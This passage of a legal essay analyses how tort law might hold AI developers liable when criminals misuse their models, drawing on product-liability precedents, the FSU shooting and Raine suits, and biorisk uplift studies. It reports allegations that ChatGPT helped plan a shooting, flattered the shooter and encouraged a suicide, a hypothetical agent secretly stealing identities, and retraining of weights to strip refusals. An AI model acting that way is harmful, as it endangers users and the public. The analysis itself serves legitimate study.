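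William Hoeveler, a trial judge who sat on the Third Circuit panel, agreed with the result but doubted that it would last. He wrote that the value of both decisions as precedents depended largely on "a slender and temporal reed", the fact that the crimes were unforeseeable. He added that courts might recognise new duties if violence continued and manufacturers kept ignoring available safeguards. His point fits New Jersey and Oklahoma well, but it fits New York less well, because the judge in the Tylenol case found no duty even though the crime had happened before. Federal judges were applying state law in each case, so courts in other states, such as Florida or California, need not follow the decisions.

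### Guns and ammunition

Makers of guns and ammunition have mostly won such cases too, although their products are dangerous as sold. The Third Circuit cited a 1996 New York ruling that an ammunition maker had no duty to prevent criminal misuse, however foreseeable. In an Oklahoma case over the murder of Heather Rich, which reached the Tenth Circuit in 2000, the trial court found no evidence that the person who delivered the ammunition should have foreseen that the recipients would use it to kill her. The court treated the murder as the supervening cause.

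Congress then passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Its exceptions include suits against sellers who knowingly break the laws on gun sales. It also allows some design claims, but if someone fired the gun in a deliberate crime, the Act treats that crime as the only proximate cause. Gun cases since 2005 are therefore weak evidence of what judges would decide without a statute. Congress has given AI developers no comparable immunity.

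### A duty to guard anthrax

Florida's highest court reached a different result in a case about theft. In autumn 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to several addresses, including the Florida offices of American Media. Robert Stevens, who worked there, inhaled it and died. His widow, Maureen Stevens, sued the US government and Battelle, a private research institute. She alleged that the anthrax came from their laboratories and that their security was poor. According to her complaint, samples had been going missing from an Army laboratory since 1992, and Battelle had not checked the backgrounds of staff with access to the anthrax. The government replied that it owed no duty of care to a stranger and could not control an unknown thief.

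The majority in *United States of America, Et Al. v. Maureen Stevens, Etc* (Anstead, 2008) held that a laboratory owes the public a duty of reasonable care to keep such materials from being stolen and spread. Under Florida law, anyone whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" must act carefully, and the duty grows with the risk. The court also relied on section 302B of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under an official comment to that section, people must guard against another person's crime if their own actions have created a recognisably high risk of it. The case for a duty was stronger because potential victims could do almost nothing to protect themselves once the anthrax was loose.

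The government tried to present its failings as mere omissions, since the law seldom holds people liable for failing to help. Anstead answered with an example from a torts textbook, in which a train driver's failure to blow the whistle is treated as driving the train badly. In the same way, poor security was a careless way of running a laboratory.

The ruling let Stevens go ahead with her case, but she still had to prove that the laboratories had been careless and that this had caused her husband's death.

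The closest AI parallel is the theft of model weights, which worries Ramakrishnan. A developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon resembles the laboratory, because it has custody of something dangerous and can choose how well to secure it. The Florida court did not confine the principle to lethal substances, which weakens the objection a developer could make that anthrax kills by itself, while a stolen model only helps someone who already intends harm. The court relied on an earlier case about a hire car, which is no more dangerous in itself than a chatbot. Criminals had attacked a British tourist whose car had a number plate that marked it as a rental. The tourist's claim could proceed because the hire company should have known that criminals in parts of Miami were looking for such cars.

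### The Florida State University suits

*Stevens* could now matter to a group of cases against OpenAI. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised Phoenix Ikner, the man charged, on weapons and on where and when he would find the most victims (Fortune, 2026).

Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued in federal court in May 2026. Her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment (carelessly giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it) (News4JAX, 2026). In August, a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

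Joshi's complaint alleges that ChatGPT identified guns from Ikner's photographs, explained how to operate them and discussed how many deaths would attract national news coverage. It also alleges that the chatbot flattered Ikner and reinforced his beliefs, and that the system failed to flag the conversations for human review. These allegations imply three alternatives: a model that refused such questions, one that agreed less readily with its user, or a monitoring system that alerted staff.

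OpenAI denies wrongdoing and asked the court in the autumn of 2026 to dismiss the suits. In the earlier of two motions, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In a later motion against three suits, it argued that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, a question on which courts already disagree (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

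One victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The motions still appear to be pending as of early December 2026.

In claiming that it had no duty to warn, OpenAI treats its alleged failure as an omission. If Florida law governs, the plaintiffs can respond with the train whistle example. OpenAI was running the system that answered Ikner, so failing to notice danger in those conversations was arguably a careless way of running it. OpenAI could reply that *Stevens* involved an exceptionally dangerous substance and a history of missing samples, while ChatGPT is an everyday tool that nearly everyone uses harmlessly.

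### How a hosted model differs from a sack of fertilizer

The fertilizer companies had no control over their product after the sale, and this counted in their favour. The same factor does not help a developer that hosts a model, because the developer is still operating it when a criminal types a question and can refuse to answer, end the conversation or suspend the account.

An AI developer also has far more information about its users than ICI had about its buyers. ICI's product went through a farm cooperative to someone using a false name, so the company could only guess at buyers' intentions from what buyers were usually like. An AI developer receives each user's messages. This weakens OpenAI's argument that it could not have known, but does not defeat it, because staff cannot read every conversation, and hunters and novelists also ask how guns work. Much depends on what Ikner typed and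 what an automated monitor could reasonably have inferred from it. A judge should hesitate to decide those factual questions before either side has presented evidence.

The rule about harmless ingredients also fits less well here. The bombers had to change the fertilizer chemically before it was dangerous, but someone who gets a harmful answer from a hosted model has not changed the model. OpenAI's point about factual information is the best available substitute for the rule, since a fact about how a gun works is harmless until someone acts on it. That point is convincing for facts printed in the gun's manual, but less so if a model selects facts and combines them into advice for a user who has revealed a violent purpose.

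Unlike fertilizer, a chatbot can also encourage its user, for example by flattering them or approving of a plan. Russell found the Oklahoma City bombing independent because nothing about the fertilizer sale had prompted it. If a plaintiff proves that a chatbot encouraged a user and that this influenced them, the crime looks less independent. The allegation that ChatGPT reinforced Ikner's beliefs could therefore matter more to causation than the allegations about guns, although it may be harder to prove.

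Victims of AI misuse have one advantage over the Port Authority in proving foreseeability. The leading developers now test their models for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and publish safety frameworks that discuss those dangers. This is evidence of what the whole industry expects, not just one company, and that kind of evidence counted in *Arcadian*. Their disadvantage is that a judge who thought decades of fertilizer bombings were too few to make another foreseeable could also find the first AI-assisted biological attack unforeseeable. Foreseeability is easier to prove for more ordinary violence. Joshi says that such attacks had happened before and that OpenAI knew there would be another. If the evidence supports her, the shooting would be harder to dismiss as a remote possibility.

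The fertilizer decisions also raise a fairness concern that applies strongly to AI. The Third Circuit feared exposing manufacturers to endless liability for outlandish misuse, and cited a New Jersey court's example of a man who trims his nails with a power saw. A general-purpose model can be misused in more ways than a saw, so a judge could reasonably recognise a duty only for kinds of misuse that are grave and well known, or only where a user's own messages revealed the danger.

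### Why open weights are closer to fertilizer

A developer that publishes weights is much like the fertilizer companies after a sale. It cannot see who is running the model, refuse a request or take the model back. Downloaders can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. The developer could then cite a New York case about an injury on a machine whose safety guard someone had removed. The state's highest court held that a maker is not responsible for a later change that makes its product substantially more dangerous, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". New Jersey courts, by contrast, can hold a maker responsible for an alteration it could have foreseen and prevented.

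The comparison has limits. A sack of fertilizer runs out, while one published set of weights can serve any number of criminals for years. The Port Authority's complaint also concerned a decision the companies had made before the sale, when they still had full control. An AI developer makes similar decisions about what to remove from the training data, how to test the model, and whether to publish it at all. The court in *Arcadian* held that the manufacturers had no duty to consider terrorists when making decisions before a sale, but it did not say that manufacturers always make those decisions well.

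If a duty depended only on control, a developer that hosted its model and watched for misuse would face claims over every sign it missed, while one that published the weights would face none because it had given up any chance to intervene. Courts should not reward developers for giving up control, and they can avoid doing so by following *Stevens*. The laboratories' duty in that case came from their own decision to work with something dangerous, whether or not they could control the thief. The decision to publish weights can also create danger, depending on what the model can do. A court could therefore find a duty for a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but not for one that can do little more than summarise documents.

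## Choosing the alternative safeguard to compare

Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model and uses it to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The patient's family could argue that the developer should have hosted the model, removed malicious code from its training data, tested it for longer, or never released it. But a court might call a hosted model a different product, doubt that more testing would have changed anything, and hold that not releasing a model is not an alternative design. The family's choice of alternative could therefore decide the case before anyone weighs risk against utility.

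A valid alternative meets four requirements:

1. It was feasible when the developer released the model.
2. It would have prevented or reduced this harm.
3. It would not have created equal or greater danger elsewhere.
4. It would have left the product recognisably the same.

### Feasible at the time of release

A safeguard is feasible if the developer could have adopted it with the knowledge and technology of the time. California's instruction 1204 refers to the time of manufacture, and the U.S. Senate bill to the time of sale or distribution. Methods invented after that time do not count. It is easy to show that an output filter was feasible if the developer already ran one on an earlier model. It is harder to show this for unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge, if researchers had tried it only on small models. An expert would have to explain why it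 would also have worked on a much larger one.

Unlike published weights, a hosted model has no clear release date. Ramakrishnan describes hosted release as a continuous activity in which the developer keeps running and updating the model. A filter invented six months after launch could still have protected someone who used the model in the seventh month. A negligence claim can cover the developer's failure to add that filter, but a product claim tied to the original date of sale might not.

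### Preventing this harm without adding another

A case about body armour shows how an alternative can fail on both points. During a traffic check in Missouri in April 1985, David Tate shot and killed a state trooper, Jimmy Linegar. Linegar's vest stopped all five bullets that hit it, but the fatal bullet entered about three and a quarter inches below his armpit, where the vest left his side exposed. His family argued that the manufacturer should have sold a wrap-around vest, and a jury awarded them $1.5 million. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit overturned the award in *Linegar v. Armour of America, Inc* (1990).

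The judges noted that a wrap-around vest also needs an armhole. Another trooper, Don Phillips, testified that his wrap-around vest left a four-inch opening under the arm, so the same bullet might have missed that vest too. The court did not decide the case on this ground, but the point applies to AI. The hospital patient's family would need evidence that the missing safeguard would have stopped this criminal, who might have reworded the request or used another model.

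A claim that the developer should have tested more is especially hard to prove. The family would have to show that longer testing would have revealed the danger, that the developer would have acted on the result, and that this would have prevented the attack. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, argues that this requirement will defeat many negligence claims. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax it. When a company fails to give a warning, for example, some courts presume that the injured person would have heeded one. One federal appeals court held that a judge or jury may infer causation if carelessness made a particular kind of accident more likely and that kind of accident then happened. Even so, a plaintiff who proposes a filter has less to prove than one who proposes more testing.

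*Linegar* also shows how a safer design can create new danger. Linegar's vest was cooler, more flexible and cheaper than a wrap-around one. Phillips kept wearing that style with his summer uniform even after the Patrol had issued him a wrap-around vest. The judges reasoned that if manufacturers could sell only the most protective style, some officers would not wear it and some police forces would buy fewer vests.

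An AI safeguard can also create new dangers. A model that refuses to discuss suicide at all will not give harmful advice, but it may turn away someone it could have persuaded to call a doctor. A model that cannot find software flaws is less useful to criminals, but also to the people who repair those flaws. If the new dangers are as serious as the harm avoided, the alternative fails. Ordinary inconvenience, such as a slower answer, does not disqualify an alternative, but jurors weigh it against the alternative's benefits.

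### Comparing like with like

In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk*, decided by the Fourth Circuit in 1974, a passenger was injured when a Volkswagen microbus hit a telephone pole. She was in the front centre seat, and the van had no engine ahead of the cab to absorb the impact. She argued that this gave her less protection than a conventional vehicle would have. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk*, the court required a manufacturer to take reasonable care over crash safety, considering the vehicle's type, purpose, price and usefulness. It held that the design was not defective, because the loss of protection was reasonable in a vehicle meant to carry many people or a lot of cargo in a small space, as Legal Realist's *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk A.G* explains. The fair comparison was therefore with similar vans, and one that carried as much and protected its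 passengers better would have been a much stronger alternative than an ordinary car.

The Eighth Circuit took the same approach to Linegar's vest. "A manufacturer is not obliged to market only one version of a product," the court wrote. Otherwise no company could sell convertibles, and every boater would have to buy a full life vest instead of a flotation cushion. The Missouri State Highway Patrol could see how much the vest covered and had chosen that style.

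By this reasoning, a developer of a small model that runs on a phone does not have to match every safeguard of a model that runs in a data centre. But a filter that blocks instructions for making nerve gas leaves a general-purpose chatbot recognisably the same, because hardly anyone uses a chatbot to get them.

The argument that the buyer chose the design is weaker when the victim is a stranger. The officer wearing the vest could see the gap that endangered him, but the hospital patient did not choose the model and gained nothing from its lower price or greater flexibility. A manufacturer also still has duties to its own customers when its design is lawful. In *House v. Armour of America*, the Utah Supreme Court let a widow pursue a claim that the same manufacturer should have warned her husband, Lieutenant Fred House, about the limits of his body armour. A developer that sells businesses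 a version with fewer safeguards would be wise to tell them which safeguards are missing.

### Is hosting an alternative to publishing the weights?

A developer sued over published weights would argue that a hosted model is a different product. A hospital or law firm that downloads the weights can run the model without sending confidential data to anyone. Researchers can examine its workings, other companies can retrain it freely, and all of them can keep using it if the developer shuts down. No hosted service offers all of this. On this view, open weights are like the microbus, a product with its own purpose, and a court should compare them only with other open-weight models.

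The plaintiff would answer that the weights are the same whether the developer hosts the model or releases it for download. Someone who only types questions might not notice the difference. Volkswagen would have had to build another vehicle to satisfy the injured passenger, but an AI developer can host the model it already has. Ramakrishnan treats the method of release as a choice that negligence law can examine, so a developer that picks the riskier method without a good reason is more likely to be liable. Ramakrishnan also observes that a hosted service can log how people use it, while victims of an attack with a downloaded model will often struggle to prove which model the attacker used. If courts refused to compare the two methods, they would therefore reward developers for giving up control.

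The plaintiff has the better argument when the victim is an outsider. If hosting is treated as an alternative, downloaders' losses in privacy, research and retraining still count against it, and they may outweigh the harm it would avoid. Calling the hosted model a different product would end the case without that weighing. This distinction matters less in negligence, where jurors judge the developer's decision to publish. In a product case, a careful plaintiff would also propose an alternative that keeps the weights open, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

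### What the Raine family pleaded

Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the teenager died by suicide, allegedly with ChatGPT's encouragement. The family alleges that the chatbot failed to disengage and that keeping users engaged conflicted with its safety rules. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), by Arnold & Porter, a law firm writing for defendants, describes the alternative safeguards that plaintiffs in such cases propose. These include a hard refusal, which always declines requests for self-harm content, and automatically ending the conversation when a user is in crisis. Plaintiffs say that companies omitted or withdrew these safeguards for business reasons.

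Proof that a company had withdrawn a safeguard would largely establish that the safeguard was feasible, because the company had already built it. ChatGPT would also remain recognisably the same product whether it refused to describe suicide methods or ended the conversation. Ending the conversation might create more danger, because it could leave a desperate person alone, while a chatbot that only refuses to describe methods can still urge the user to seek help. The family could more easily defend a version that gave a crisis line's number, or alerted a person, before ending the conversation.

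The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and that this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. This implies a later launch as another alternative. If the family relied on it, they would have to show what the extra months of testing would have revealed and how OpenAI would have responded.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, that the model had passed, and that it had built in safeguards. These arguments are good against a negligence claim but less useful against a design claim under *Barker*, because a carefully tested model can still lack a safeguard whose benefits would have outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI also alleged that Raine had a pre-existing mental illness, which bears on whether any safeguard would have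 saved him. When Arnold & Porter published its article in February 2026, the court had not ruled on duty, defect or causation. The firm expected such design claims to depend on evidence of feasible alternatives rather than on general complaints about engagement.

### What competitors' practice proves

The simplest evidence that a safeguard was feasible is that a competitor used it. Ramakrishnan notes that several developers now monitor conversations for signs of mental distress, so the developer of a similar chatbot would struggle to argue that such monitoring is impossible or ruinously expensive. According to Lawfare, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence.

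A plaintiff who points to a competitor's safeguard still needs evidence that it would have prevented the injury, because the competitor's use of it does not prove that it works. The competitor may have adopted it to reassure the public, or its product may attract more vulnerable users.

Following industry custom also does not prove that a developer was careful. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another Learned Hand opinion, in which the court held a tugboat owner to a higher standard than custom. Two tugs had lost their barges in a gale because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. This is particularly relevant to frontier AI, where a handful of companies compete closely and set the custom between them. If each skips a test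 because its rivals do, their shared practice is poor evidence that the test was not worth doing.

The Senate bill would treat compliance with safety regulations similarly. A product that broke an applicable safety rule would automatically be defective with respect to the risk the rule addressed. Compliance would count in the developer's favour, but the claimant could still win.

### "Do not release" as the alternative

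Sometimes a plaintiff cannot name any safeguard that would have worked and can argue only that the developer should not have released the model. Design-defect law offers little help here because it involves comparing one version of a product with another. Comment e to section 2 of the Third Restatement provides a narrow exception to the need for an alternative when a design is "manifestly unreasonable", meaning that the product is very dangerous and has little social value.

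The comment's example is a toy gun that fires hard pellets fast enough to injure children. If the product is a "toy gun", then water pistols and guns that fire soft pellets are safer alternatives. If buyers specifically want the realism of hard pellets, there may be no safer version, and the plaintiff needs the exception. The outcome for an AI developer also depends on how its product is described. A general-purpose model that helps millions of people write, study and program has far too much social value to qualify for the exception, but a version tuned solely to produce malware for criminals might qualify.

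The Senate bill contains the same exception but does not define "manifestly unreasonable" or mention low social value. So a claimant could argue that an extremely dangerous model qualifies no matter how useful it is. But judges would more likely adopt the Restatement's meaning, because the bill otherwise follows section 2(b) closely.

The remaining route is negligence, and scholars disagree about whether it can succeed. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that courts ask only narrow questions about care. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to ask similarly whether an AI developer used well-established safety practices, not whether it should have built the model at all. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan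 quotes, Weil adds that some harms will come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In those cases, a court could not name a precaution the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a serious remaining danger can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, one judge said that a club should not play cricket on a ground where doing so creates a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan argues that society accepts the ordinary risks of driving but has not accepted the release of AI systems whose makers cannot control them. Jurors also receive a broad instruction to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. A developer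 that told them its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this defence.

Ramakrishnan is right that a decision to release can be negligent, but these precedents only weakly support such a claim about a useful model. A drug too harmful for anyone to take is close to the worthless product in comment e, and the cricket club won its case because the risk was small. Neither precedent involved something that benefits millions of people and might, in rare cases, cause a disaster. Ramakrishnan also accepts that judges sometimes dismiss claims against a whole activity because they doubt their own competence or defer to legislators. Weil may therefore be right about what many judges would do, even if the law allows them to go further.

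Weil proposes strict liability and helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would impose it. The bill is aimed at cases like that of an AI agent that secretly steals people's identities after a user asks it to start a profitable business. The developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort (a legal wrong that entitles the victim to sue) had a human done it, and if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. Victims would not have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take. The bill would not help the hospital patient's family, because the criminal who used the model intended the attack.

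The family would do better to argue for something narrower than "never release". They could say that the developer should have waited until it had tested a particular defence, or that it should have given the model only to verified security researchers at first. Both proposals give jurors a specific decision to assess and preserve some of the model's benefits. They also weaken Weil's objection, since a developer that does not know how to make a model safe for everyone may still know how to delay it or limit who gets it.

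## Estimating the harm a safeguard would prevent

Once an injured person has named an alternative safeguard, someone has to estimate how much harm it would have avoided. For the lawn mower, a manufacturer can count foot injuries with and without a guard and subtract one from the other. Nobody has such records for a catastrophe that has never happened, so an expert can only break the estimate into factors, estimate each one and multiply them.

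### The formula for harm avoided

Five quantities are enough for a first estimate:

- N is the number of people who would attempt the crime with the model's help in a year;
- p is the chance that each would succeed without the model;
- a is the chance that the model adds, so that each succeeds with probability p + a;
- L is the size of the harm from one success;
- s is the share of these attempts in which the safeguard denies the criminal the model's help.

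Without the safeguard, the expected loss is N × (p + a) × L a year. With it, a share s of the criminals fall back to p, their chance without the model. The harm avoided each year, H, is therefore

H = N × a × s × L

Suppose 100 people a year would use a model to attack hospital computers. One in 1,000 would succeed without the model and five in 1,000 with it, so the model raises the chance of success by four in 1,000. Each successful attack does $50 million of harm. The expected loss is 100 × 0.005 × $50 million, or $25 million a year. A filter that stops half of the attackers from using the model would prevent 100 × 0.004 × 0.5 × $50 million, or $10 million a year. The filter is worth adding if it costs the developer and legitimate users less than that each year.

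People whom the filter blocks can still attempt the attack without the model, and some will succeed. Using the full five in 1,000, which gives $12.5 million, would therefore overstate the harm prevented unless the safeguard stopped the attempt altogether, for example because the developer alerted the police in time. The formula can also give too low a figure. If the model tempts people who would otherwise never have tried, their whole chance of success counts as added risk.

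The value of s depends on the safeguard and on how hard criminals work to get around it. The other factors describe the criminals, the model and the world around them. The most disputed of these is a.

### Marginal risk

The factor a reflects marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that from tools people already have, including other models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around marginal risk because they thought people arguing about open-weight models were often measuring the wrong thing. For example, researchers had found that open-weight models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. The same information was on the internet, so the finding did not establish that the models had made anyone more dangerous.

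The framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In two preliminary assessments of their own, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open-weight image models had made these much easier to produce and defences were weak.

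Such judgements go out of date quickly. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AI models could complete just over 10% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in early 2024 and half by 2025, when one model had also completed tasks that usually require more than ten years of human experience. A court would need an estimate of *a* for the date of release.

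The estimate also depends on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with the world as it is or with another way of releasing the same model. The second comparison applies if the plaintiff says the developer should have hosted a model instead of publishing its weights. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe, because users can get around its safeguards too.

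Kapoor and colleagues state that their framework cannot determine whether to release a model, partly because it provides no way to weigh added risk against added benefit. Risk-utility balancing adds that comparison.

### What open-weight models have changed

In early 2024 the natural baselines were web search and hosted models. Criminals can now also use many capable open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best of these were only four to eight months behind the best closed models.

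Developers now consider how much risk a model adds relative to comparable models in their own risk assessments. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released with the company's first open-weight model in November, compares Beam with 12 other open-weight models on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. Beam came first with 61%, but the lowest score was 48.3%, and 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Reflection rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it does not materially worsen the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. By that standard, a model can far outscore human experts and still add little risk if comparable open-weight models do so too.

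Reflection also ran a trial in which 20 novices planned how to make a biological weapon with the help of either Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, or an early version of Beam. Scores averaged 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam. This is some evidence that Beam would not have been a criminal's first choice, but Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and covers a single pathogen. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. If refusals explain part of the gap in scores, the gap could shrink once someone retrains Beam's published weights to remove the refusals.

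### How substitutes reduce a safeguard's value

A person whom the safeguard blocks may turn to another model. If that model would add b to the chance of success, the safeguard removes only the difference:

H = N × (a − b) × s × L

In the hospital example, suppose that an open-weight model already on the internet would add three in 1,000 to a criminal's chance. The filter would then lower a blocked criminal's chance by only one in 1,000, and the harm it avoids would fall from $10 million a year to $2.5 million. A $6 million filter that was worth adding before would no longer be worth it. If the other model is just as useful to criminals, the filter avoids no harm, however well it works.

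Substitutes are rarely perfect, however. The other model may be weaker, harder to set up or unknown to the criminal. It may also become available only later. If an equally useful open-weight model appears six months after release, the filter prevents $5 million in harm during those six months and none afterward. That could still justify a temporary safeguard.

A developer being sued has an incentive to overstate b. Suppose two companies are about to publish equally capable weights, and no comparable model is available yet. Each argues that its own release adds no harm because the other company will publish anyway. But together the two releases add $20 million in harm a year (100 × 0.004 × $50 million), which would not occur if neither company published. If courts accepted this argument from both companies, neither would be responsible for that harm.

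Tort law has dealt with a similar problem. Suppose two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and destroy a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. American courts generally hold both people liable, even though each can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway. The comparison is imperfect, because a criminal may use only one of the two models, but the reason for rejecting the excuse is the same.

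The related excuse that other developers do the same is no better, as the tugboat radio case showed.

When estimating the harm a safeguard would prevent, the fairest rule is to count other models only if they were already available when the developer made its decision, not if it merely predicted their release. Nobody can recall published weights, so they remain available whatever the developer does, just as web search does. But the law can still influence a rival's future release, and a court that expects one company to take reasonable care should assume that its rival will too.

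Even under this rule, small steps can add up. If ten developers release models in turn, and each model adds 0.5 in 1,000 to the chance of success beyond the last, each step causes $2.5 million of expected harm a year and the ten together cause $25 million. The formula accounts for this correctly if each developer is held responsible for the harm its own step adds. A rating such as "Limited" can hide the combined harm, because any step that is not "material" counts as zero.

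The baseline on release day also leaves out what happens later. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. But it points out that users can retrain a model after release and weaken its protections, and recommends setting explicit triggers for reassessing the added risk. Once weights are published, a finding of higher risk would come too late to withhold them, so the developer should account for likely modifications in its first estimate.

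### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

The most detailed estimates of a catastrophe concern epidemics caused with AI's help. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on laboratory problems. That increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

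The experts also considered two countermeasures. One was to require the most advanced models to stay closed, with safeguards against users who try to trick them. The other was for major economies to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the two together brought the forecast risk back close to its original level, whether AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus.

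This result supports safeguards in general, but a plaintiff could not use it to estimate the value of a single developer's filter, because the result combines a rule for every advanced model with a measure that AI companies do not control.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sets out the factors for attacks by lone individuals or very small groups. The model starts with the number of people at each level of training, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many of those the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. This raises the number of people able to do the technical work from 89,000 to 981,000,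 but Righetti assumes that fewer than one in a million people would try each year, even among trained biologists.

Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own figures. The ranges in brackets are meant to contain the true value with 90% probability.

| Estimate | Without the new AI abilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
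| Yearly chance, reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers' median | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The reviewers were responding to Righetti's analysis rather than starting afresh, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be. The ranges are also very wide. With the new abilities, Righetti's high estimate of deaths is about 250 times the low one, while the abilities increase the central estimate only sevenfold.

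Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year is for AI systems in general reaching a certain level of ability with no further safeguards, not for one company's model. To value one developer's safeguard, an expert would still have to estimate how much harm that developer's model adds beyond what other models would cause, and what share of attempts the safeguard would stop.

### Do models help novices in a real laboratory?

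These forecasts assume that AI could enable many more people to do difficult laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the largest public trial of its kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual misuse filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

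Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks and usually got further before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. These results make a very large effect unlikely for the models of that time, but they are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

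Studies of written and computer work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The study had only 57 participants, who knew which group they were in, and some had experience in testing AI models, but even the low end of the range is a large effect.

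The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds (range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes success as almost five times more likely, but odds are the ratio of successes to failures. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% of the AI group had succeeded, not 47%. Anyone using the result in the formula needs both groups' success rates.

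Transformer also reports that the institute's internal studies found novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This finding does not establish how much AI helped, since five people in Hong and colleagues' internet group succeeded without it.

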